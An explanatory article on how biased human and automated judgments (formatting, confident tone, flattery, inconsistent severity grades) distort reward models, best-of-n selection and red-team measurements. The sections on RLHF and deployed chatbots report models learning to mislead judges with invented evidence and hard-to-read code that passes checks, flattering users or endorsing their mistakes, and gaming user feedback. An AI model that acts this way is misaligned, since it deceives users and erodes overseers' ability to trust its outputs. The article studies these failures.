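Most chatbots format their answers with markdown, which uses simple codes such as asterisks for bold type and hash signs for headings. In his April 2026 study, Soumik compared how people and automated judges reacted to this formatting. A language model wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Two people and five automated judges chose between the answers in 30 of these pairs.

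| Judge | Share choosing markdown |
|---|---|
| Two people combined | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

Four of the five automated judges chose markdown much more often than the people did, but the human figure is fragile because it comes from only two people, Soumik and a volunteer. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik excluded a third person who had picked "Response 1" all 30 times. He puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, but that doesn't account for how different the result might have been with two other people.

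The automated judges are also older models, and they received the markdown symbols, whereas the people saw the headings and bold type those symbols produce. In the full set of 50 pairs, most of the automated judges showed the strongest preference for markdown on technical and factual questions and the weakest on creative writing. Soumik accepts that they may have been responding to a real advantage in readability on the technical and factual questions, although he considers the overall preference a bias.

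A larger experiment suggests that people can like formatting much more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time, such as by turning prose into a list. The model then rewrote the result back into an ordinary answer, so that both versions being compared were rewrites. There were 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair, with the majority deciding. Reward models favoured the list in about 90% of pairs, and the human majorities did so about as often.

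Part of the gap between 57% and 90% exists because the 90% figure counts the majority preference among three people. If each person had an 80% chance of preferring the list, the majority would prefer it in about 90% of pairs. The rest of the gap may come from the questions. Those behind the 90% figure were single sentences from LMArena and often suited a list, while Soumik's pairs included creative writing. One of the studies had only two people, so chance could also explain much of the gap.

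People did not share all of the models' biases, so an automated judge's bias toward a feature is a poor guide to whether people have it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness). On average across the five, people's choices had a slight negative correlation with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), while the reward models' choices had a positive one (+0.36). Automated judges chose the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

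These experiments suggest that layout itself can change some people's verdicts. They don't show that the size of that effect is the arena's 11% or 19%, because they compared whole layouts, while the arena compared amounts of bold type in answers that also differed in content.

### Confident wording and missed errors

A confident tone could do more harm than a list if it makes judges less likely to notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now several generations old. In hidden instructions, they told the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

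Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. A separate group's ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68).

The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the main comparison and used their own checks to estimate the true error rates. That makes the result more credible, but their checks weren't independent of their hypothesis.

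A judge's general impression of an answer may also affect how they rate its factual accuracy. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers paired with the wrong questions. The workers rightly marked the answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A hesitant tone might lower accuracy ratings in the same way.

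In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone by changing only a few words, which kept the content closer to constant. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a short scenario, with an AI's moral verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

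People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. In a model that adjusted for error type, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. The difference between hedged and neutral wording could easily be due to chance. Tone had no detectable effect on how far people agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system, so a company that asked judges only about trust would have missed the drop in reported errors.

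The percentages for tone seem to include sound explanations, which contained no errors. People reported errors in 39% to 69% of the flawed explanations, depending on the type of error, which would average about 58%. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound ones, and including these brings the average down to roughly the level of the tone percentages. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, as well as worse at finding real ones. Fewer identifications in police lineups are ambiguous in the same way, since they can reflect greater caution or better recognition. However, the effect of confident wording was largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest errors to notice.

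A more confident tone doesn't always make an AI's response more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also changed people's ratings, but led fewer people to switch sides. This is compatible with the other results, because someone can distrust an emphatic claim about a question they already have a view on, yet still fail to check the reasoning behind a confident answer.

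Judges can be right to respond to tone, because a hedge is useful evidence if a model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read the record of a puzzle task in which one partner told another where to place a piece, then decided whether to accept the resulting move. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the second partner sent only a generic message, 57.1% when the message described the move, and 36.4% when it also hedged. People who could see the board accepted 30.1%.

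People were also better at telling right moves from wrong ones with hedged messages than with generic ones, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Much of this improvement may have come from the description, which gave them something to check. In an exploratory condition, messages were hedged only when the model's measured uncertainty passed a threshold. People then accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and did not show the same improvement.

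## What training does with swayed judgments

Suppose two answers give equally good advice on descaling a kettle, but judges choose one slightly more often because it has bold headings. A reward model trained on those choices receives only the texts and the labels, with no record of why the judges chose each answer.

Let q stand for an answer's quality and f for the amount of some surface feature, such as bold type. If judges respond to both, then

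P(A wins) = σ(q_A − q_B + b(f_A − f_B)),

where b measures how strongly the feature sways them. Grouping the terms by answer gives

P(A wins) = σ((q_A + b f_A) − (q_B + b f_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score of q + bf in place of q. With enough labels and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted scores therefore approach q + bf, plus a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. If b is 0.5, two extra units of bold type in the worse answer offset a one-unit gap in quality, so the better answer wins 50% of the time instead of 73%.

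A reward model fitted perfectly to swayed judgments predicts the judges' verdicts as well as any model could, so checking it against more verdicts from the same judges won't expose the bias.

### Effects that cancel and effects that stay

A preference for one side of the screen has a different result. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

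Suppose judges of chatbot answers had an equally strong preference for the right-hand side. An answer one unit better than its rival would win 92% of the time on the right and 40% on the left. If the interface randomises the sides, the better answer wins 66% of comparisons overall, compared with 73% if position had no effect. The fitted gap between the two answers shrinks from 1 to about 0.66, but the better answer still scores higher, and two equally good answers still tie. The position effect would not cancel out if a company always showed its new model on the right.

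Randomising which side each answer appears on doesn't remove the influence of bold type, because the bold type moves with the answer. The same reasoning applies to the other influences on judges. A randomly chosen suggested score is unrelated to the text, so it mostly adds noise. An automated judge that favours lists tends to suggest high scores for answers that contain them, so people influenced by its suggestions pass that preference on to the reward model.

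### Choosing the best of 64

A small bias changes few individual verdicts, but developers use reward models to choose among many candidates. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes n answers to the same question, and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score.

Suppose that q and f vary independently among the candidates, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score q + bf then has a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), so the winner's expected score is √(1 + b²) × M, where M is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. On average, each unit of score brings b / (1 + b²) units of f with it. Multiplying the two gives

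expected f of the winner = b / √(1 + b²) × M,

expected q of the winner = 1 / √(1 + b²) × M.

M is about 2.34 for 64 candidates, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

| Bias b | Winner's surface feature f | Winner's quality q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
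| 0.5 | 1.05 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 1.05 |

A b of 0.1 is roughly the size of the association between bold type and winning in the French arena. At that level, the winner has a little more bold type than the average candidate and is almost as good as the winner under unbiased selection. With a b of 1, the winner has more of the feature than about 95% of candidates, and its quality is 0.7 units lower than under unbiased selection. It is still much better than a candidate picked at random, whose expected quality is 0.

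Small biases can add up. Twenty-five independent features with a b of 0.1 each would reduce quality as much as one feature with a b of 0.5. Adding candidates has a diminishing effect, since the table in John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) implies that M rises only from 1.54 for 10 candidates to 2.51 for 100.

The weakest assumption is that q and f are independent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that surface features tend to be correlated with one another and to carry some information about quality. If the correlation between f and q is ρ, the winner's expected f becomes

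(b + ρ) / √(1 + 2bρ + b²) × M.

With ρ = 0.5 and no bias, the winner would still have 1.17 units more of the feature than average, so an increase in length or bold type after training doesn't prove that judges were biased. A bias can also lower quality without increasing the feature. If better answers tend to be plainer (ρ = −0.5), a bias of b = 0.5 leaves the winner with an average amount of the feature but lowers its quality from 2.34 to 2.03.

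Reinforcement learning produces a similar shift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If q and f are independent and normal, as before, average quality rises by β and the average amount of the feature by βb. In practice, quality has a ceiling, because an answer can't be more than completely correct, while there is nearly always room for more words or emphasis. Late in training, further gains in reward may therefore come mostly from the surface feature.

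### Amplification in real training runs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, trained two small chatbots with a reward model. They then edited the reward model to respond less to attributes such as length and flattery, and repeated the training with the same starting points, prompts and schedules. An automated judge rated the quality of the chatbots' answers to 100 new prompts, with instructions not to reward style, and separately flagged answers much longer than the request warranted.

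| Chatbot | Training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily long | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made Qwen's answers much wordier and hardly any better. Training with the edited version mostly avoided this, which is good evidence that the reward model's biases were the cause. The original reward model had a much smaller effect on Llama, where a rise from 66% to 70% on 100 prompts could easily be chance.

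The best-of-n results fit the formula less well. The formula predicts that the winner of 256 candidates should have about 60% more of the favoured feature than the winner of 16. But with the original reward model, the share of unnecessarily long answers stayed at 65% for Qwen and rose only from 70% to 74% for Llama. Two possible reasons are that a yes-or-no flag is a coarse measure and that candidates from one small model may not differ much in padding.

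*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives a clearer example, because the researchers planted the bias by adding training data that favoured certain formatting. Selected answers contained more formatting as the number of candidates grew. With a reward model biased towards both bold type and lists, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

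### Agreeing with the user

The feature f can also be part of the content, such as agreement with the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues study questions that contain a false belief and compare answers that endorse it with answers that correct it. They average, over all pairs, the log-odds that judges prefer the endorsing answer. If the verdicts fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives endorsing answers a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds are above zero.

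A reward model can learn to favour correction even when judges slightly prefer endorsement in most pairs, if they firmly reject a few blatant cases of flattery. Suppose the endorsing answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. Its log-odds of winning are 0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −2.94 in the tenth. The average is −0.11, and because it is below zero, the reward model favours correction.

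For best-of-n selection, they prove that the share of endorsing answers changes by

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

where g is 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 otherwise, U is the share of possible answers that score no higher than this one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. With 64 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile of the reward is about 34 times as likely to be returned as it would be in a single draw, while one at the 90th percentile is about a twelfth as likely. The result depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring answers. A reward model that favours corrections on average could still make a chatbot more flattering if its few favourite answers are flattering ones.

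Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake over answers that correct it. For each question, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting from more candidates made the chatbot agree with users' mistakes more often on those questions and less often on the others.

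These experiments start from finished reward models, so they test how reward affects behaviour but not whether biased judges caused the reward to favour endorsement. A reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones might produce similar results. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Arena votes are cast by the person who asked the question, but the conjecture is untested.

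### Errors that favour neither side

Many wrong labels are probably random mistakes. Wu tested how many of these a reward model can tolerate by randomly flipping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training two small models on the result. Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in unaltered test pairs. The 86-million-parameter model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, and the 2-billion-parameter model's margin halved at 32.6%.

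Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped and by 4.5 points when 30% were. The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why the drop was small. If an answer should win 90% of comparisons and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, it wins 74%. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, but the same answer still scores higher.

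A halved margin matters less than a change in the order of the candidates, because halving every score would leave the same one of 64 candidates first. Flipping labels did change the order. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flipped it disagreed on 20%, though some disagreement would probably follow any retraining. When Wu used the altered reward models to choose between up to 64 answers, the benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were flipped and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even at 50%, the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

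Random errors in the labels also seem to strengthen a reward model's biases towards surface features. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped. Perhaps a reward model relies more on length when the labels are a less reliable guide to quality.

Errors did the most damage when the answers were close. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed 40% of the clean model's preferences when the flips were in the pairs with the smallest margins, and 23% when they were in the pairs with the largest. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Judges are probably also easiest to sway on these pairs, so real errors may be more harmful than the same number of random ones. But choosing the slightly worse of two similar answers makes little difference to a user.

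The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where judges repeated 68% of their preferences after three days, gives a rough idea of the real error rate. Suppose each verdict has an independent chance e of departing from the judge's stable preference. Two verdicts then agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68,

which gives an e of 0.2. That is within the range in which Wu's margins halved, but the retest was small. Wu's flips also came on top of errors already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% of labels.

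### What the swapped choices show

In Wu's other experiment, people failed to object to 91% of secretly swapped choices. This doesn't imply a far higher error rate in the labels, because the swap came after the choice. A company would already have recorded the original click, and the swap wouldn't change that label.

The written justifications suggest that people often had some reason for their original choice. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the justification matched the answer they had picked, in 21% it matched the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. In the remaining 9%, they noticed the swap. At most, these results show that people are weakly attached to their choices, which gives more reason to doubt judges' explanations than their labels.

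In the same experiment, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels in only 56.1% of comparisons, when guessing would have given 50%. This doesn't show whether the participants or the labels were wrong, and on some questions people may want different things.

### Approval that rises without correctness

Training on human approval could also make a model better at seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Judges had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

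Human verdicts shaped the rewards. For questions, one reward model was trained on arena votes and another on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programs, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
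|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the judges tried. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less.

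In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The training code cut the passages so short that roughly 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage at all, so it had almost no access to q in the formula and could reward little besides persuasive features.

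Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with arena votes, this time giving the full passages to both the reward model and a newer model that could handle them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas their rerun of the original setup had again shown no improvement. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore a major problem, but perhaps not the only one. In the programming experiment, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

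Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that many companies train with shortened texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. That fairly describes some judging, but it is a poor reason to give the chatbot too little text to answer the question.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still holds for those models. The finding shows what can happen when neither the chatbot nor the reward model can check whether an answer is true. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, where answering truthfully may be the easier way to earn a reward.

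### Feedback from users of deployed chatbots

For much larger systems, the evidence is mainly users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

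OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That was an early assessment, and because several changes happened at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It does show that a model can please users in a trial and still behave in ways its developer considers harmful.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test, in which each version of a chatbot answered at least a million prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users would respond with a heart. A version trained with moderate weight on this reward received 9.7% more hearts than the standard chatbot, and one trained with heavy weight received 28% more. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

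The timing of feedback may explain this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots already in public use, reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. They also tend to rate the final answer rather than the chatbot's clarifying questions. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore favoured long answers over useful questions, and flattery over substance. The developers stopped using it as a direct training reward and kept it only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

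## Severity grades and expert panels

A single severity grade or panel verdict can settle a question such as whether a company delays a release, whereas a preference label is one of thousands that a reward model learns from. To grade severity, a judge has to turn a description of harm into a number or category. Research on punitive damages shows that people who agree about the harm can still disagree widely about the number.

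### Shared outrage and erratic awards

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, gave personal injury cases to 899 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. Some rated how outrageous the company's conduct was and others rated how severely it deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. The rest set an award in dollars. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 people at random and taking their median answer. The median rating of one simulated jury predicted another's well, but the median award did not.

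In a follow-up paper, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman report that in one part of their first study, differences between the cases explained 40% of the variation in punishment ratings but only 3% of the variation in dollar awards. The rest came from differences between the people who judged the same case.

Their explanation is that a dollar scale has a bottom but no top and no fixed reference point. Psychologists had seen the same problem when they asked people to assign numbers to the loudness of tones. Answers varied greatly unless the experimenter first gave one tone a value, known as a modulus, as a reference for the others. One participant preferred having no modulus because "I could just place the tone where it seemed to belong".

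Suppose two jurors agree that case B is twice as bad as case A, and case C four times as bad as A. One thinks $100,000 is about right for A, and so awards $200,000 for B and $400,000 for C. The other starts at $5 million and awards $10 million and $20 million. Although they agree about how the cases compare, the second juror's award in the mildest case is far larger than the first juror's award in the worst.

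When the researchers replaced each dollar award with its logarithm, which makes a rise from $10,000 to $100,000 count as much as a rise from $1 million to $10 million, differences between cases explained 46% of the variation. People's awards therefore reflected their shared view of the cases about as well as their ratings did, but a few enormous sums obscured it in the raw dollar figures.

### The same ranking with different grades

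Red-team judges usually rate findings on a scale with a maximum, which prevents arbitrarily high scores, but they can still disagree about how serious a finding must be to count as "severe".

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studies harms that chatbots cause to disabled people, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Four annotators with disabilities and relevant expertise rated how harmful each of 175 prompts was, from 1 to 5. They also gave each prompt three separate grades of mild, moderate or severe, for how urgently it needed a response, its legal consequences, and the harm to the person.

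The annotators ranked the 12 categories of harm in almost the same order (ρ = 0.99), but one annotator's median harm rating was 2 and another's was 4. Agreement on the three severity questions was only moderate (α between 0.43 and 0.56).

Krippendorff's α compares how much judges disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all their grades:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

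Krippendorff's α is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Unlike ρ, it is lower when judges rank everything the same way but use different parts of the scale. Suppose one judge grades three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another grades them 3, 4 and 5. One common version of α measures disagreement as the squared gap between two grades. Each response has a gap of 2, so the observed disagreement is 4. The average squared gap between any two of the six grades is also 4, so α is 1 − 4/4 = 0, although the two judges rank the responses identically.

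The contrast between 0.99 and 0.43 overstates the problem because the two figures measure different things. The ranking compares categories by their average harm rating across at least ten prompts, and averaging removes much of the disagreement about single prompts. The harm ratings themselves had an α of 0.63. Kim and colleagues also say that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings.

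Still, the difference between the annotators' medians matters in practice. All four would give a company much the same answer about which kind of harm to work on first, but if the company held back a release whenever someone gave a 4, the decision could depend on who did the grading.

The same thing happened when they judged chatbots' actual responses. Two annotators labelled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, without knowing which of three models had written it. They disagreed on 143 of them (27.2%), and their agreement beyond chance, κ, averaged 0.31. A fifth person settled the disputes, calling 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe. Including these decisions raised each model's harm rate about 6 percentage points above its rate among undisputed responses, but the models stayed in the same order.

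### What a study with high agreement did differently

Severity grades don't always produce this much disagreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 17 judges rate 2,904 responses from four models and reported an α of about 0.80.

The judges had training and a scale that described each grade by its consequences. A 4, for example, meant "significant harm with long-lasting consequences". Such a description is closer to a modulus than the word "severe" alone. Rubric exemplars can also bring the scores of harsh and lenient graders closer together, although they may not help graders agree on which cases are worse.

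The subject matter probably also contributed. Van Doren and Ford's prompts were requests for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. People may agree more readily about harm in these areas than about whether an answer sounds pitying. The *DisaBench* labels support this explanation, because the same annotators agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and hardly better than chance about pity (κ = 0.09).

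A third possible reason is that the four models in Van Doren and Ford's study behaved very differently. Judges rated about 62% of one model's responses as harmful but only about 11% of another's. A wide spread of responses increases the disagreement expected by chance and so raises α, even if judges are no more precise. With an observed disagreement of 0.5, α is 0.8 if the expected disagreement is 2.5, but only about 0.3 if it is 0.7.

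These numbers are invented, but the study contains a similar pattern. Agreement was notably lower for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model with the fewest harmful responses. Van Doren and Ford attribute this to its many refusals rather than to real disagreement about harm. An α of 0.80 for a mixture of refusals and dangerous instructions therefore doesn't show that judges could reliably tell a 3 from a 4. The two studies differed in too many ways to show how much the training or the written definitions helped.

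### Equivalent prompts, very different ratings

Judges' standards can also shift from one item to the next. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person gave 100 out of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

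Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from their wording, and compared the harm ratings each person gave the two prompts in a pair. The ratings were within 15 points in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more dangerous, but people rated the other as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

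Most people were therefore fairly consistent, at least on these few pairs. Some of the moderate gaps may have been reasonable, because the researchers decided which prompts were equivalent. A reader might take a request to maximise a reactor's output as an engineer's question, but a 0 is hard to justify when the request involves disabling the shutdown system.

In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same question twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 of these, they judged that the person probably had no real opinion, as with the greeting that one judge rated 10, 50 and 100. In 14 others, the person seemed to have weighed different considerations each time. One person gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model an 87 and later a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the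 first time and evasive the second. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how often judges lack an opinion in general.

Removing the most inconsistent judges also changed the group's verdicts, flipping 18.6% of majority verdicts in small samples. The remaining judges gave higher harm ratings, so removing the others had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for calling a prompt harmful. A company couldn't easily select consistent judges in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

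### Where an attack starts to count as a success

Red-team reports often reduce grades to an attack success rate, which requires deciding which responses count as successes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to their automated judge.

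To measure how much this matters, the researchers applied eight automated evaluators to the same responses from two older Llama models. One evaluator looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were different prompts for GPT-4o. For one of the two attacks, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. The table shows that attack's success rate according to the human labels and the two evaluators whose results for the two models differed most.

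| Who or what judged the responses | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| The first author | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A reader could conclude from the HarmBench classifier that Llama-3 was the more robust model, and from OpenAI's tool that it was the less robust one. The HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, and the human labels showed no clear difference. Six of the eight evaluators scored the models within a point of each other.

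The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 attacks on Llama-3 that the author had counted as successes. Most of the missed attacks involved fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool scored each response without the request, and it flagged many refusals that only mentioned bombs or weapons. A clearer definition of harm might have resolved some of the disagreement about fake news, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is an error.

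The cutoff alone made a large difference for one GPT-4o prompt, which used a harm scale from 1 to 5. The attack's success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The cutoff hardly mattered for another prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, because nearly all the scores were at one end or the other. If human grades cluster in the middle of a scale, the success rate would be sensitive to the cutoff, and a suggested grade that anchors judges half a point higher could change that rate a good deal.

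High overall agreement can hide problems like these. All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but 918 of those were failures. The evaluators split on the other 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the author counted as successes.

Larger differences appeared regardless of which evaluator was used. The second attack altered the models to suppress their tendency to refuse, and every evaluator rated it more effective than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A reported tenfold difference in how often two attacks work is therefore more credible than a reported two-point difference in safety between two models.

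### What discussion did to mock juries

An organisation might hope that judges who disagree will reach a better verdict by talking. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested how discussion affects awards by dividing 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 juries of six (a few had five). Each jury considered one of 15 personal injury cases, which its members read and watched an actor read aloud. The defendant companies were of similar size, and each had already paid $200,000 in compensation.

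Before deliberating, each juror privately rated how much punishment the company deserved, from 0 to 8, or set punitive damages in dollars. Each jury then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous answer. Afterwards, the jurors repeated both steps with the other measure. The order of the two measures made no significant difference. The table compares private and jury judgments for six of the cases.

| Injury | Average rating before discussion | Average jury rating | Median award before discussion | Median jury award |
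|---|---|---|---|---|
| A container of molten sulphur fails and injures a seaman | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| A child swallows a large amount of allergy medicine | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| A train hits a car at a crossing | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| A baldness cure damages a man's skin | 2.71 | 2.48 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Radiation from a monitor makes a secretary ill | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
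| A child's pyjamas catch fire | 1.10 | 0.77 | $0 | $0 |

Discussion made juries harsher in serious cases and more lenient in mild ones, a pattern known as group polarisation. The shifts were modest on the rating scale, but dollar awards rose dramatically in the most serious cases. In the mildest cases, awards had little room to fall. About a fifth of juries awarded at least as much as their most punitive member had wanted before the discussion.

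Schkade and colleagues discuss two explanations for why discussion can make a group's views more extreme, both supported by earlier research. One is that people want to compare well with the rest of the group, so someone who wants to seem tough on careless companies becomes tougher after learning that others are tough too. The other is that a group leaning one way will mostly produce arguments for that side, some of which are new to each member. When a group is split evenly between opposite extremes, discussion tends to pull people towards the middle.

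Discussion also made awards less predictable in dollar terms. The standard deviation of the jury awards was about $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the median private award within each jury. Most of the increase came from the higher average, because large awards vary more than small ones on an open-ended scale. Spread rose with the average in essentially the same way for individuals and juries, so juries don't seem to have deliberated erratically.

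Some awards became more alike in proportional terms. In the allergy medicine case, the middle 80% of private awards ran from $50,000 to $10 million, a 200-fold range. The middle 80% of jury awards ran from $1 million to $50 million, a far wider range in dollars but only a 50-fold one. Differences between cases also explained more of the variation in juries' judgments than in individuals' judgments, both for ratings (53% versus 34%) and for dollar awards (10% versus 1%).

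Those comparisons favour juries, because a jury pools six opinions and should be steadier than one person. It is better to compare the jury's award with the median of its six members' private awards. Schkade and colleagues say that median would have been more predictable than the award the jury agreed on. When they compared separate sets of juries on the same 15 cases, ratings correlated at 0.69 and dollar awards at 0.24.

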